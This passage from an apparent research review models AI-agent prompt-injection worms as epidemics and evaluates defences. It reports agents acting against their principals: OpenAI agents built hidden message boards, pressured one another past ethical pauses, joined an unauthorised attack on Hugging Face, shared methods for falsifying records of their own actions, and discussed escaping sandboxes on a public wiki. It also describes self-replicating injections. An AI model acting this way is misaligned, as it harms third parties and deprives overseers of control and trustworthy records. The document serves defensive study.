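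Reply trees do not fit the simplest branching process, however. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) tested them against a critical process (R = 1), in which a tree's depth and width should grow with the square root of its size. On Moltbook, larger discussions were much wider but hardly any deeper, because most comments answered the original post. A model with a single offspring distribution for posts and comments would miss this. A reply also does not necessarily mean that an agent was infected, since agents can answer a post without adopting anything in it.

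Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, did publish reproduction numbers from Moltbook. They searched 370,737 posts from the site's first 12 days for mentions of 47 capabilities, such as Python, automated trading or prompt injection. They then calculated

R0 = 1/(1 − f)

where f is the share of agents that had mentioned a given kind of capability, among agents that had mentioned any. The result was 3.53 for capabilities with both harmless and harmful uses, 2.33 for harmless ones and 1.26 for risky ones. For prompt injection alone it was 1.09.

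The formula gives a value above 1 whenever any agent mentions the capability, as Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge, so these figures can't show whether mentions were spreading. In an SIS model, the formula holds for the share infected at one time, once that share has stabilized, whereas f includes every agent that had ever mentioned the capability. The figures also depend on the population chosen, and counting all 46,872 agents on the site lowers the highest one from 3.53 to 1.39.

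Zerhoudi and colleagues also report that R0 would stay above 1 even if transmission fell by 70% and recovery sped up. This result too appears to come from the formula. They say that R0 falls in proportion to transmission, so a 30% cut should lower it from 3.53 to 2.47. They instead report 2.01, which is what the formula gives if f falls by 30%. If R0 is calculated that way, no intervention can bring it below 1.

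Their timing test is more informative. They shuffled the times of the mentions 1,000 times while keeping which agent posted in which community. For harmless and mixed-use capabilities, the real timing was unlikely to arise by chance, which is consistent with agents picking up topics from each other. For risky capabilities, chance could easily explain the timing. The test also counts only mentions, so it treats an agent that posts a warning about prompt injection the same as one that has adopted an injected instruction.

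## What has been observed outside designed outbreaks

In nearly every study so far, researchers planted the instruction themselves, so they knew where each chain began. Outside these experiments, nobody chooses the seed, and the available records rarely show which agents read which messages. During 2026, agents left large numbers of messages on a social network, on a German wiki and on OpenAI's internal servers. These messages show agents influencing each other, but none of the records supports a reliable estimate of R.

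### Injected instructions on Moltbook

Researchers who watched Moltbook for 72 hours in January 2026 counted 506 posts carrying injected instructions, or about seven an hour. Estimating R from this count would also require knowing how many agents read each post, how many of those adopted the instruction, and how many of those passed it on. A single account could have written many of the posts, and some posts may not have asked readers to repeat the instruction.

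Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook for self-propagating ideas and found attempts, but none was very successful. This fits their experiments on a simulated copy of the site, where text alone never spread beyond the first reader. They consider the risk real but currently limited.

A search of public posts can miss some spread. If an agent reads an instruction on Moltbook, saves it to its memory and passes it on by email, the site has no record of the infection. Similar posts can also be mistaken for spread. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, the instructions that spread well tended to share themes such as consciousness, persistence and science-fiction role-play, largely regardless of the idea they carried. The researchers suggest that models may associate these themes with the spread of ideas. Two Moltbook agents could therefore write very similar posts without either having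 read the other's.

### OpenAI's self-replicating injections

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI published "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, had found injections that made an agent carry out an unwanted task and copy the injection into its own output. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the finding to June 27.

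CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had also trained the attacker behind these injections to make the model repeat them where others could read them. The finding shows that an automated attacker can produce self-copying injections when copying is one of its goals, but it is not evidence of how often ordinary injections copy themselves.

In OpenAI's examples, agents copied the injection into emails, files, code comments and Slack messages. The agents in the email and file examples ran on research versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and the agent in the Slack example ran on GPT-5.5. All the examples took place in simulated environments, and OpenAI reported no sign of such injections in real security incidents.

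Cross notes that in each example one agent reproduces the injection, not a chain of agents. The examples show that some models will write out a new carrier, but not how often they do so, how many agents would read it, or whether it would work as well as the original.

### Thousands of messages on a German wiki

DSEwiki is a largely dormant German programming wiki that anyone can edit. In September 2026, four independent researchers reported that AI agents had been using it as a message board. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), agents using 3,700 self-given names posted 18,000 messages over six weeks, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own. Fortune (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months.

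The agents appear to have been working on web research tasks with a time limit, and they left each other answers. Willison (2026) gives the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents started posting lists of links on May 24, and a moderator cleaned them up on June 2. Activity rose sharply on June 16, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. Activity dropped to zero on June 22, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down, then resumed in one last burst on July 1 and 2.

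The slow start followed by rapid growth resembles an epidemic curve, but it could also reflect how many agents OpenAI chose to run. If the company launched many more in mid-June, edits would have jumped even if each agent was no more likely than before to influence another. If it stopped them on June 22, the outbreak is right-censored, and we can't tell whether the activity would have died out by itself.

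Some messages clearly affected other agents. TechSpot reports that one agent posted a tip and another said it had used the tip successfully 14 minutes later. Some agents could respond to questions almost immediately because others had already answered them on the wiki. When agents noticed a moderator deleting pages, they made backup copies, which kept carriers in circulation longer.

The researchers had only the posts. Agents that read an answer and wrote nothing don't appear in the data, so the researchers could not calculate what share of readers joined in. Counting names is also an unreliable way to count agents, since one agent could use several names and two agents could pick the same one.

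Volunteers looking for more sites have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most finds are a handful of posts, and many lack independent confirmation. One volunteer had his own agent search for the odd names and repeated phrases that appeared in the original data. Such a search selects for sites that resemble DSEwiki, so the resemblance is weak evidence that agents carried the habit from one site to another.

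### The message board behind the Hugging Face attack

Another set of messages began inside OpenAI on May 12, when an agent in training needed a file it could not reach. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agent asked for the file in a note on Artifactory, an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and the notes grew into a message board, although OpenAI had meant these agents to work in isolation from each other. In early July, heavy use by agents caused an outage, and OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also cleared the board.

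A second board appeared on July 8, during a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the events from OpenAI's records. One agent started the board, and more than 50 others found and joined it within a few hours. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test was scoring them.

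The best field evidence that agents take up plans from one another is an attack on Hugging Face. On July 11, an agent posted a way into the company's systems. After another agent confirmed that it worked, hundreds of agents left other projects to join the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period quickly took part. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but believed it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers.

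Individual cases show how a message could change an agent's behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that recognised it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. Some agents that came across the board refused because they judged the activity unethical, and left.

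Agents on the board also gave each other work. One acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments made while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, and 9 had at some point received an assignment that led back to the coordinator. The sample is small, so the share among all agents could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. Still, the coordinator's influence travelled over more than one hop in a setting that nobody had designed for the purpose.

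Agents also used the board to share methods for falsifying the records of their own actions, but only about 7% of the agents in the data used these methods. The conversion rate on the same board can therefore be high for one idea and low for another.

### Transmission, a common source or the same idea twice

If one agent does something unusual and another does the same an hour later, the second may have learned it from the first. Both may also have read the same web page, or each may have come up with it independently because they run on the same model and are stuck on the same problem. Only the first explanation involves transmission between agents, but all three can produce a curve in which the behaviour starts with one agent and becomes common.

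About 95% of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a single internal model, and the agents tended to be stuck in the same way. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task would look for a way around it using its few tools, one of which was the service where other agents had left messages. Many agents could therefore find the board on the same day without being told where it was.

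Training may also have been a common source of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI found that severe forms of unauthorised communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the internal model. It thinks the behaviour began when the model generalised from other training tasks in which agents were meant to work together. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents that built the July board had trained while the earlier board existed. If using a board had helped agents earn rewards in training, later agents could have tended to look for one without reading a message about it.

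Willison similarly asks whether training may have taught the model to use DSEwiki, so that new agents would not need to be told where to go. The dates are consistent with a shared tendency but don't prove one. Agents made test edits to another wiki on May 11, one day before the first note on OpenAI's internal service, although they were doing different tasks.

The clearing of OpenAI's first board resembles EvoMal's removal test, in which researchers withdrew the planted skills. OpenAI took the service offline on July 5 and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents had a new board by July 8. The old messages were gone, so they probably did not prompt agents to build the new board. Training or independent reinvention better explains how it started, but the agents' later conduct on it could still have spread through messages.

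In another case, OpenAI reports that two agents made the same discovery independently. On July 9, one agent gained extra access to the machine running its test, and a second agent obtained the same access later that night. Someone who had only the two times could easily have recorded the second agent as the offspring of the first.

Some details are much easier to explain by transmission than by coincidence. Agents on the July board consistently began their messages with the same two letters, an arbitrary choice that hundreds of agents are unlikely to have made separately. When an agent reports using another agent's specific tip minutes after it appears, that is also easier to explain by transmission. Records of what each agent read are stronger evidence, and Wijk and colleagues used them to trace many messages from writer to reader. Running the same agents on the same tasks without a board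 would also help, by showing how many of them behave this way anyway.

Wu and colleagues consider how the agents first converged on a shared board. The agents could have learned of it through an unrecognised channel inside OpenAI's systems, from common task inputs or from information already on the public web, or they could have discovered it independently. Wu and colleagues conclude that the convergence alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart, and treat the hidden channel as a hypothesis.

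### Why the boards do not give a value of R

Nobody appears to have published a reproduction number for either board. The July records come closest to supporting one because they include what agents read as well as what they wrote. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their records cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, although the times of individual actions are approximate.

Calculating R from these records requires deciding what counts as an infection. Wijk and colleagues distinguish agents that had read the board, agents that had written to it and agents that had joined the attack, and each definition would give a different R. None of these definitions corresponds to a single self-propagating instruction, because the agents were exchanging a changing mixture of requests, findings and plans.

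Choosing a parent for each infection would be even harder. In the simulated offices of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an agent usually became infected after reading a particular colleague's document. A newcomer to the message board could read posts by dozens of agents before doing anything, so any of them might be the parent. If the first 50 or so agents all responded to the founder's messages, the founder has about 50 offspring and the others have none. If each agent instead drew in two more, it would take about five hops to reach the same total. An R of 2 among the early agents would suggest sustained spread, while the first pattern would depend entirely on the founder.

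The number of agents also changed for reasons unrelated to transmission. OpenAI launched more on July 10 and 11, and many of them joined the board. By the morning of July 12, many runs had ended, including those of all the attack's identified central coordinators, and activity against Hugging Face dropped. Wallinga and Teunis's timing-based method would credit earlier agents with infecting the new arrivals. It could also make transmission appear to fall when the agents had only reached the end of their runs.

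The 90% figure covers agents that had found the board and were active there, most of which had impossible tasks and were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests, and only about 1,200 took part on the board. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many agents would have joined the attack if someone had shown the board to all of them.

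One could instead estimate R from the sizes of many incidents, as Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith did for monkeypox, but this requires a record of small incidents as well as large ones. OpenAI has acknowledged that there is no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour during training, testing and use (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). An agent that leaves a note nobody answers is unlikely to make the news, so the publicly known incidents are probably the larger ones, and an estimate based on them would be too high.

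Even a good estimate for these agents might not apply to the ones that customers use. OpenAI ran the ExploitGym tests without many of its normal safeguards. It later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test could drop more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. Such a large change in how often agents start misbehaving would affect the number of seeds and could well affect how readily agents join in.

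### Tencent's account of seeding, contagion and recovery

The OpenAI incidents led Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab to propose a general explanation in September 2026. They suggest that an agent doing a legitimate task occasionally comes up with a prohibited shortcut by itself, which they call accidental mutation. Contagion occurs when another agent comes across the shortcut and adopts it, and that agent may then pass it on. Recovery occurs when an agent recognises what it is doing and stops. The group gets out of control if the shortcut spreads faster than agents recover and people contain it.

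Even if only one run in 10,000 produced a seed, a company that launched 30,000 agents would expect about three. How far the plan then spread would depend on how readily other agents went along with it and how many of them came across it.

Wu and colleagues' hand-over test, RogueHandoff-20, measured adoption in 20 scenarios. The agent caused harm in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of tasks where it inherited unsafe work with an instruction to continue. These figures count only prohibited actions that the agent carried out, not talk of a harmful plan.

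The researchers also asked the agents directly to do the same harmful things. The agents caused harm more often when they inherited the work than when they were asked directly, by 5 to 45 percentage points. An agent's refusal of a harmful request therefore does not reliably predict that it will refuse to finish harmful work that another agent appears to have started.

If each of the 20 scenarios ran once, a single harmful outcome would be 5%, so the results for normal tasks amount to at most one case. Even a configuration with no harmful outcomes in 20 independent runs could have a true rate as high as about 14%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is too small to measure how often rare seeds occur.

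A modified model wrote the inherited work, and the researchers placed it in the agent's context as earlier progress on the task. They note that messages agents exchange naturally may differ in authority, format and content. An agent might find it easier to ignore a message-board post from an unknown agent than text that looks like the first half of its own assignment.

Wu and colleagues state that their results measure susceptibility and do not demonstrate an outbreak. The OpenAI incidents don't supply the missing evidence, because they inspired the explanation and so can't test it independently. They also fit one part of it rather poorly. In the explanation, seeds may be rare and most cases come from contagion, but OpenAI's impossible tasks seem to have led many agents to look for shortcuts on their own.

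## Interventions and the part of transmission they reduce

A defence can end an outbreak without stopping every infection if it brings R below 1. R is the product of how readily agents convert, how many encounters each infected agent leads to, and how long the agent and its carriers stay infectious, so lowering any one of these far enough is sufficient. Most tests of defences cover one step, in a single agent or a short chain. Few measure R with and without the defence, so the defence's effect on an outbreak is usually an inference.

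### How much transmission to block

Suppose a defence prevents a share b of the infections that would otherwise happen. R drops to R × (1 − b), which is below 1 if

b > 1 − 1/R

In the 30-agent runs of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each agent infected early passed the infection to 1.66 others on average. An intervention would have to block about 40% of transmissions (1 − 1/1.66) to bring that average down to 1.

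| Model and source of R | R | Share of infections to block |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 30-agent runs | 1.32 | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 30-agent runs | 1.57 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 30-agent runs | 1.59 | 37% |
| All four models, 30-agent runs | 1.66 | 40% |
| Kimi-K2.6, 30-agent runs | 2.12 | 53% |
| Kimi-K2.5, AgentWorm projection | 21 | 95% |
| Minimax-M2.5, AgentWorm projection | 32 | 97% |

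The last two rows depend on contact and recovery rates that nobody has measured. The other rows come from counted infections, but 40% is probably too low a target even for those simulated groups, because saturation had already lowered R from its starting value. Blocking exactly 40% would also leave R at 1, and chains would then die out but could grow very long first. Blocking 50% would leave R at 0.83 and an average chain of six agents, while blocking 70% would leave R at 0.5 and an average chain of two.

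The formula assumes that the defence works evenly across the population. If a company fully protects 40% of its agents, and people share documents at random, R falls by 40%. But if the protected agents all belong to two departments, agents in a third may keep infecting each other as before.

The formula also counts infections rather than encounters. An agent that reads three carriers, each with a 50% chance of converting it, becomes infected 87.5% of the time. Halving the chance at each encounter lowers this to 58%, a drop of only about a third. In the 30-agent settings, each agent could receive the instruction from two to six independent documents, so a defence that halved conversion might have prevented far fewer than half of the infections.

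Two partial defences that each prevent 25% of infections prevent 44% together if they fail independently. But if the same model does both checks, text that gets past one may well get past the other. OpenAI expects attackers to keep developing new prompt injections, so any fixed defence may also weaken over time.

### Conversion: warnings and training

The simplest defence tested so far is a one-paragraph warning that Papadopoulos and colleagues added to the default SOUL.md file. It explains that some ideas promote their own spread, and instructs the agent to refuse any message that asks it both to do something and to pass the message on. They tested their first draft without refining it. With the warning in place, the four action instructions that had spread well along their chains no longer infected agents.

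They also tried to develop new instructions to overcome the warning, using Claude Haiku 4.5. None of the more than 150 candidates spread beyond one hop, and most failed to convince even the first target. In rare cases the target carried out the action but refused to pass the instruction on, which would still harm that agent's user but would end the chain.

In many meetings, the warned agent not only refused the instruction but also persuaded the infected agent to rewrite its SOUL.md and remove the instruction. The warning can therefore shorten infections as well as prevent them, much as the "cure" image did in the simulations of randomly paired agents.

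Papadopoulos and colleagues think the warning works because every instruction they could produce had to ask openly to be passed on. Vaguer instructions faded out as agents stopped passing them on. The warning might not work against an idea that spread without such a request, and they don't rule out that a more sophisticated attack could overcome it. The tests also measured infections, so they don't show how warned agents treat ordinary requests to pass something on. Such requests can also combine an action with an instruction to spread it, as when a manager asks every team to complete a safety checklist and forward it to the next team.

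Written rules were much less effective against AgentWorm. Zhang and colleagues took three sets of rules from advice that OpenClaw users had published and tested them on four models. Without rules, the attack succeeded in 65% of trials. General advice to be careful lowered this to 55%. Adding a rule to treat outside content as data, never as instructions, lowered it to 53%. Also adding a rule against changing configuration files at the request of outsiders lowered it to 37%.

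These figures come from 180 trials across the three sets, so the difference between 55% and 53% could easily be chance. The drop to 37% is more convincing but falls well short of what would end the outbreak in the paper's projection. With five contacts per cycle, the success rate would have to be below about 1% if owners clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, and below 20% if they clean up half.

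Several things could explain why Papadopoulos and colleagues' warning stopped every chain and the OpenClaw rules did not. The warning describes self-propagation itself, whereas the rules describe suspicious sources and requests. The two studies also used different models and instructions, and AgentWorm could try up to three times on each target. Some AgentWorm trials used skills, which agents install as trusted add-ons, and 50% of those still succeeded under the strictest rules. Zhang and colleagues found that agents often gave the protective rule and the injected instruction equal authority because both were in the same file. Neither team tested the other's warning, so the one that stopped every chain may not work as well in OpenClaw.

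Training can lower conversion even if the operator writes no warning. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, after training against an automated attacker, failed on 0.05% of that attacker's direct injections. It also scored above 97% on several benchmarks of indirect injection through web browsing and developer tools. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

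Those benchmarks test whether one agent does what an attacker wants, but they don't track an instruction over several hops. GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same family of models, adopted the goal in 69% of its encounters in the small groups of *Share-Borne AI Virus*. The two results are compatible because they concern different models, and many of the goals in the small groups were harmless preferences that an injection benchmark might not include. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to use a benchmark failure rate as the conversion rate in a forecast.

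In Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro already seemed to object to self-reproduction itself, treating it as wrong even when the action was harmless. The chains tested finished models, and no published study appears to compare the same model with and without training against self-reproduction. It therefore isn't known how much such training would lower R, or whether it would make models refuse legitimate hand-offs.

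### Retention: screening what agents save

In the *Share-Borne AI Virus* workplaces, agents almost never lost an instruction after saving it, so the moment of saving is a good time to intervene.

The researchers tried an off-the-shelf classifier, a model that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability. They asked it whether an agent's whole list of memories contained signs of prompt injection. It flagged all 104 infected lists in the main test and none of 104 ordinary ones. Every infected list scored at least 0.98, and every ordinary list scored at most 0.04.

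In further, smaller tests, the classifier still flagged all 12 lists in which another model had reworded the instruction, and 11 of 12 in which the instruction had a different style. It also flagged 14 lists that the study's judging model had labelled clean. All 14 contained the full instruction, but the judging model checked for text the agent wrote during that interaction, and these agents had carried the instruction over from earlier.

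The main problem was false alarms. People legitimately give their assistants standing instructions, such as always confirming the total before ordering. The researchers added 24 such entries to clean lists, and the classifier flagged every one. They then changed the classifier's question to whether the instructions seemed to come from someone other than the user. This cut the false alarms to 4 of 24, and the classifier still caught every infected list from the main test. The entries it still wrongly flagged were data-handling checklists, which resemble instructions to send data elsewhere. With only 24 examples, the actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 37%.

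The classifier usually misses a false belief stored without an instruction, and flagged only one of five lists containing such a belief. An agent could therefore keep believing something false about its user and might mention it in documents, but without directions for spreading it.

All of these tests used memory lists collected or written beforehand. The researchers did not run a group of agents with the classifier on, so nobody has measured how far it lowers R. If it removed 11 in 12 infections, it would far exceed the 40% target, but the 12 styles are a small sample and don't represent what an attacker would choose.

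Operators could also stop agents from editing their own system prompts. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, the infection rate was 69% lower when a later agent kept the instruction outside SOUL.md. However, the agents chose where to save the instruction, and those that used other files may have been less convinced by it, so locking SOUL.md might reduce transmission by less. Locking the file would also prevent agents from making useful changes to their standing instructions.

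### Copying and contacts: detectors, outbound limits and sandboxes

EvoMal's counter-prompt reduced copying, and its signed gate kept copies from reaching later tasks. Defences for messages and documents act on the same two steps.

Cohen and colleagues define replication as a model's output repeating part of its input, so their detector, Virtual Donkey, compares the model's input with its output and flags suspicious similarity. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it caught every self-replicating prompt in the test data and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless items.

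Even a 1.5% false-positive rate can produce many false alarms when real attacks are rare. If one email in 10,000 carried a self-propagating instruction, the detector would flag about 150 harmless emails for each infected one. The result also applies only to the data Cohen and colleagues tested. When agents reword an instruction, as they often did in Papadopoulos and colleagues' ideology chains, there is less similarity to detect.

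False alarms also vary greatly between detectors and kinds of text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) ran prompt-injection detectors on harmless tool outputs, the text an agent gets back when it uses a tool. The share they flagged ranged from none to over 90%. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails but 30% of tool outputs on a standard set of agent tasks. One alarm is enough to stop a task, so this detector would have stopped 69% of the tasks. A detector from Horizon-Labs flagged none of the same outputs. A low false-alarm rate on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to how much work a detector will interrupt.

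Limits on outbound connections would block agents' access to the outside service that restored the instruction at every hop in the main *Share-Borne AI Virus* experiments. A company could allow connections only to approved hosts, or ask the user before an agent uploads a file to a new destination. OpenClaw's default settings do neither for public websites. Blocking the service would also keep documents from reaching the attacker. Infected agents sent the service an average of 29 to 73 documents per 30-agent run, depending on the model.

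Blocking the service may not end the spread, since smaller outbreaks occurred without it. The researchers add that an instruction designed to work without outside connections would be harder to interrupt with network controls. They do not report how much legitimate work an approved list would block, which would depend on how many outside services people use.

Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of built-in control in OpenClaw. Execution limits restrict the agent to a few harmless shell commands or disable the shell. Sandbox isolation runs all the agent's tools in a separate container and discards any changes to its configuration file when the session ends.

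| Stage of the attack | No control | Execution limits | Sandbox isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent saved the instruction | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Agent carried out the task | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent passed the instruction on | 76% | 70% | 0% |
| All three | 65% | 0% | 0% |

Both controls bring the overall success rate to zero, but execution limits barely reduce the spread. They block only the harmful task, and a trial counted as a success only if the agent carried out that task. Agents under these limits saved and passed on the instruction almost as often as before, so R would fall by less than a tenth. An owner who watched only for harmful commands would not notice that these agents were spreading the instruction.

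Sandbox isolation stopped this attack with every model and route because the instruction never reached the real configuration file. This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it only applies to instructions that need to survive a restart, as AgentWorm's did. An instruction that an email assistant copies into a reply within the same session might spread without a saved file. The sandbox also discards legitimate changes to the configuration, and the trials did not measure how this would affect users.

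Hardly anyone seems to use these controls. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected 104 public OpenClaw configuration files from GitHub and could analyse 82 of them. None of the 82 enabled the sandbox, and three restricted execution. Fifty-one required anyone connecting to the agent to authenticate, but that doesn't help when the instruction arrives in a message the agent is already allowed to read.

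People who publish their configuration files may differ from other users, and many of the files were templates. Among 36 backups of configurations that people had actually run, none enabled the sandbox, which is consistent with a true share of up to about 10%. Inconvenience may be part of why people leave controls off. One operator reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands, and downgraded. Zhang and colleagues recommend enabling the sandbox by default, so that protection doesn't depend on each owner finding the setting.

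### Duration: why resetting agents is not enough

Resetting an infected agent does not remove the carriers it has already written. In one of the 30-agent runs, a document infected readers for 41 time steps, and it could have done so even if someone had reset its author as soon as it was written.

An early reset could still help. Infected agents in those runs apparently spent much of the generation interval waiting for a writing task, and a reset during that wait would stop them before they wrote the carrier. Someone would first have to notice the infection, perhaps by regularly scanning saved memories.

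Once carriers are in circulation, a clean-up has to find them as well as reset agents. Finding them is harder, because documents can be in mailboxes, shared folders and other organisations' systems. Similarly, Papadopoulos and colleagues expect that operators of a large network would have to reset most of the infected agents at about the same time, or the remaining ones would reinfect the rest.

Giving agents immunity may be the one exception. A plain reset leaves an agent susceptible, as in the SIS model. A reset that also adds an effective warning to the system prompt would make recovery lasting, as in the SIR model. Carriers would still circulate, but fewer and fewer of their readers would convert. The warning's results make this approach promising, though nobody has tested a reset and warning together on an ongoing outbreak.

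### Screening the most widely read documents

When transmission is uneven, defenders may not need to check everything. In the 30-agent runs, the top 20% of infected agents caused 69% of transmissions. *Share-Borne AI Virus* therefore proposes prioritizing the most widely shared documents and those of the most widely read agents. The researchers did not test this proposal.

Targeted checks could work because infected agents differ in their expected number of offspring, a variation measured by the dispersion k. If every infected agent had the same expected number, defenders would have to cover 40% of agents to prevent 40% of infections. If k is 1, the 13% of agents with the highest expected numbers account for 40% of infections, and that share of agents is smaller at lower values of k, such as the 0.79 estimated across the four models. With fewer documents to check, defenders could use a slower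 model or a human reviewer, which might also reduce false alarms. But each remaining false alarm would hold up a document that many people are waiting for.

The calculation assumes that defenders can tell beforehand which agents will cause the most infections. The 69% figure comes from ranking agents after the outbreak, when some had caused many infections partly by luck. Readership is a plausible predictor, because the three largest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their run. The study does not report what share of infections the most widely read 20% of agents caused, which defenders would need to know.

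The benefit would also differ between models. With GPT-5.6 Luna, transmission was no more uneven than chance would produce, so targeted screening would do little better than checking documents at random. With Kimi-K2.6, preventing all 19 infections caused by the largest spreader would have lowered early R substantially, from 2.12 to 1.36, but not below 1.

Screening popular documents could also prevent infections that come directly from a widely read seed document. R excludes these infections. It is uncertain whether screening would catch such a document, because the classifier was tested on memory lists. A long report with one suspicious paragraph may be harder to classify than a short list of notes.

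### The cost to cooperation

The surest way to bring R to zero is to stop agents from reading anything that other agents write, but then they can't work together. Peigne-Lefebvre and colleagues studied this conflict in *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), where a malicious instruction spread among a small group of agents working together in a simulated chemical plant. As *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) summarises the trade-off, stronger controls on coordination and closer monitoring reduce harmful behaviour but make collaboration less efficient and lower performance on tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) treats such trade-offs as part of what defines the field.

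How much a defence interferes with agents' useful work should depend on which factor it lowers. Cutting contacts removes useful messages along with harmful ones, so halving the number of documents that agents exchange could halve both R and the information they share. A defence that lowers conversion can interfere much less if it affects only the harmful text. OpenAI's training and EvoMal's counter-prompt both came close to this in their tests, with no significant loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

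But those tests mostly measured agents working alone. An agent suspicious of its peers' requests may complete its own tasks just as well but work less well with other agents, for example by ignoring a genuine warning that another agent asks it to pass on. Measuring this effect requires a team whose members depend on each other's messages, with a record of both infections and finished work. Nobody appears to have compared warnings, memory screening and limits on contacts in this way on the same team.
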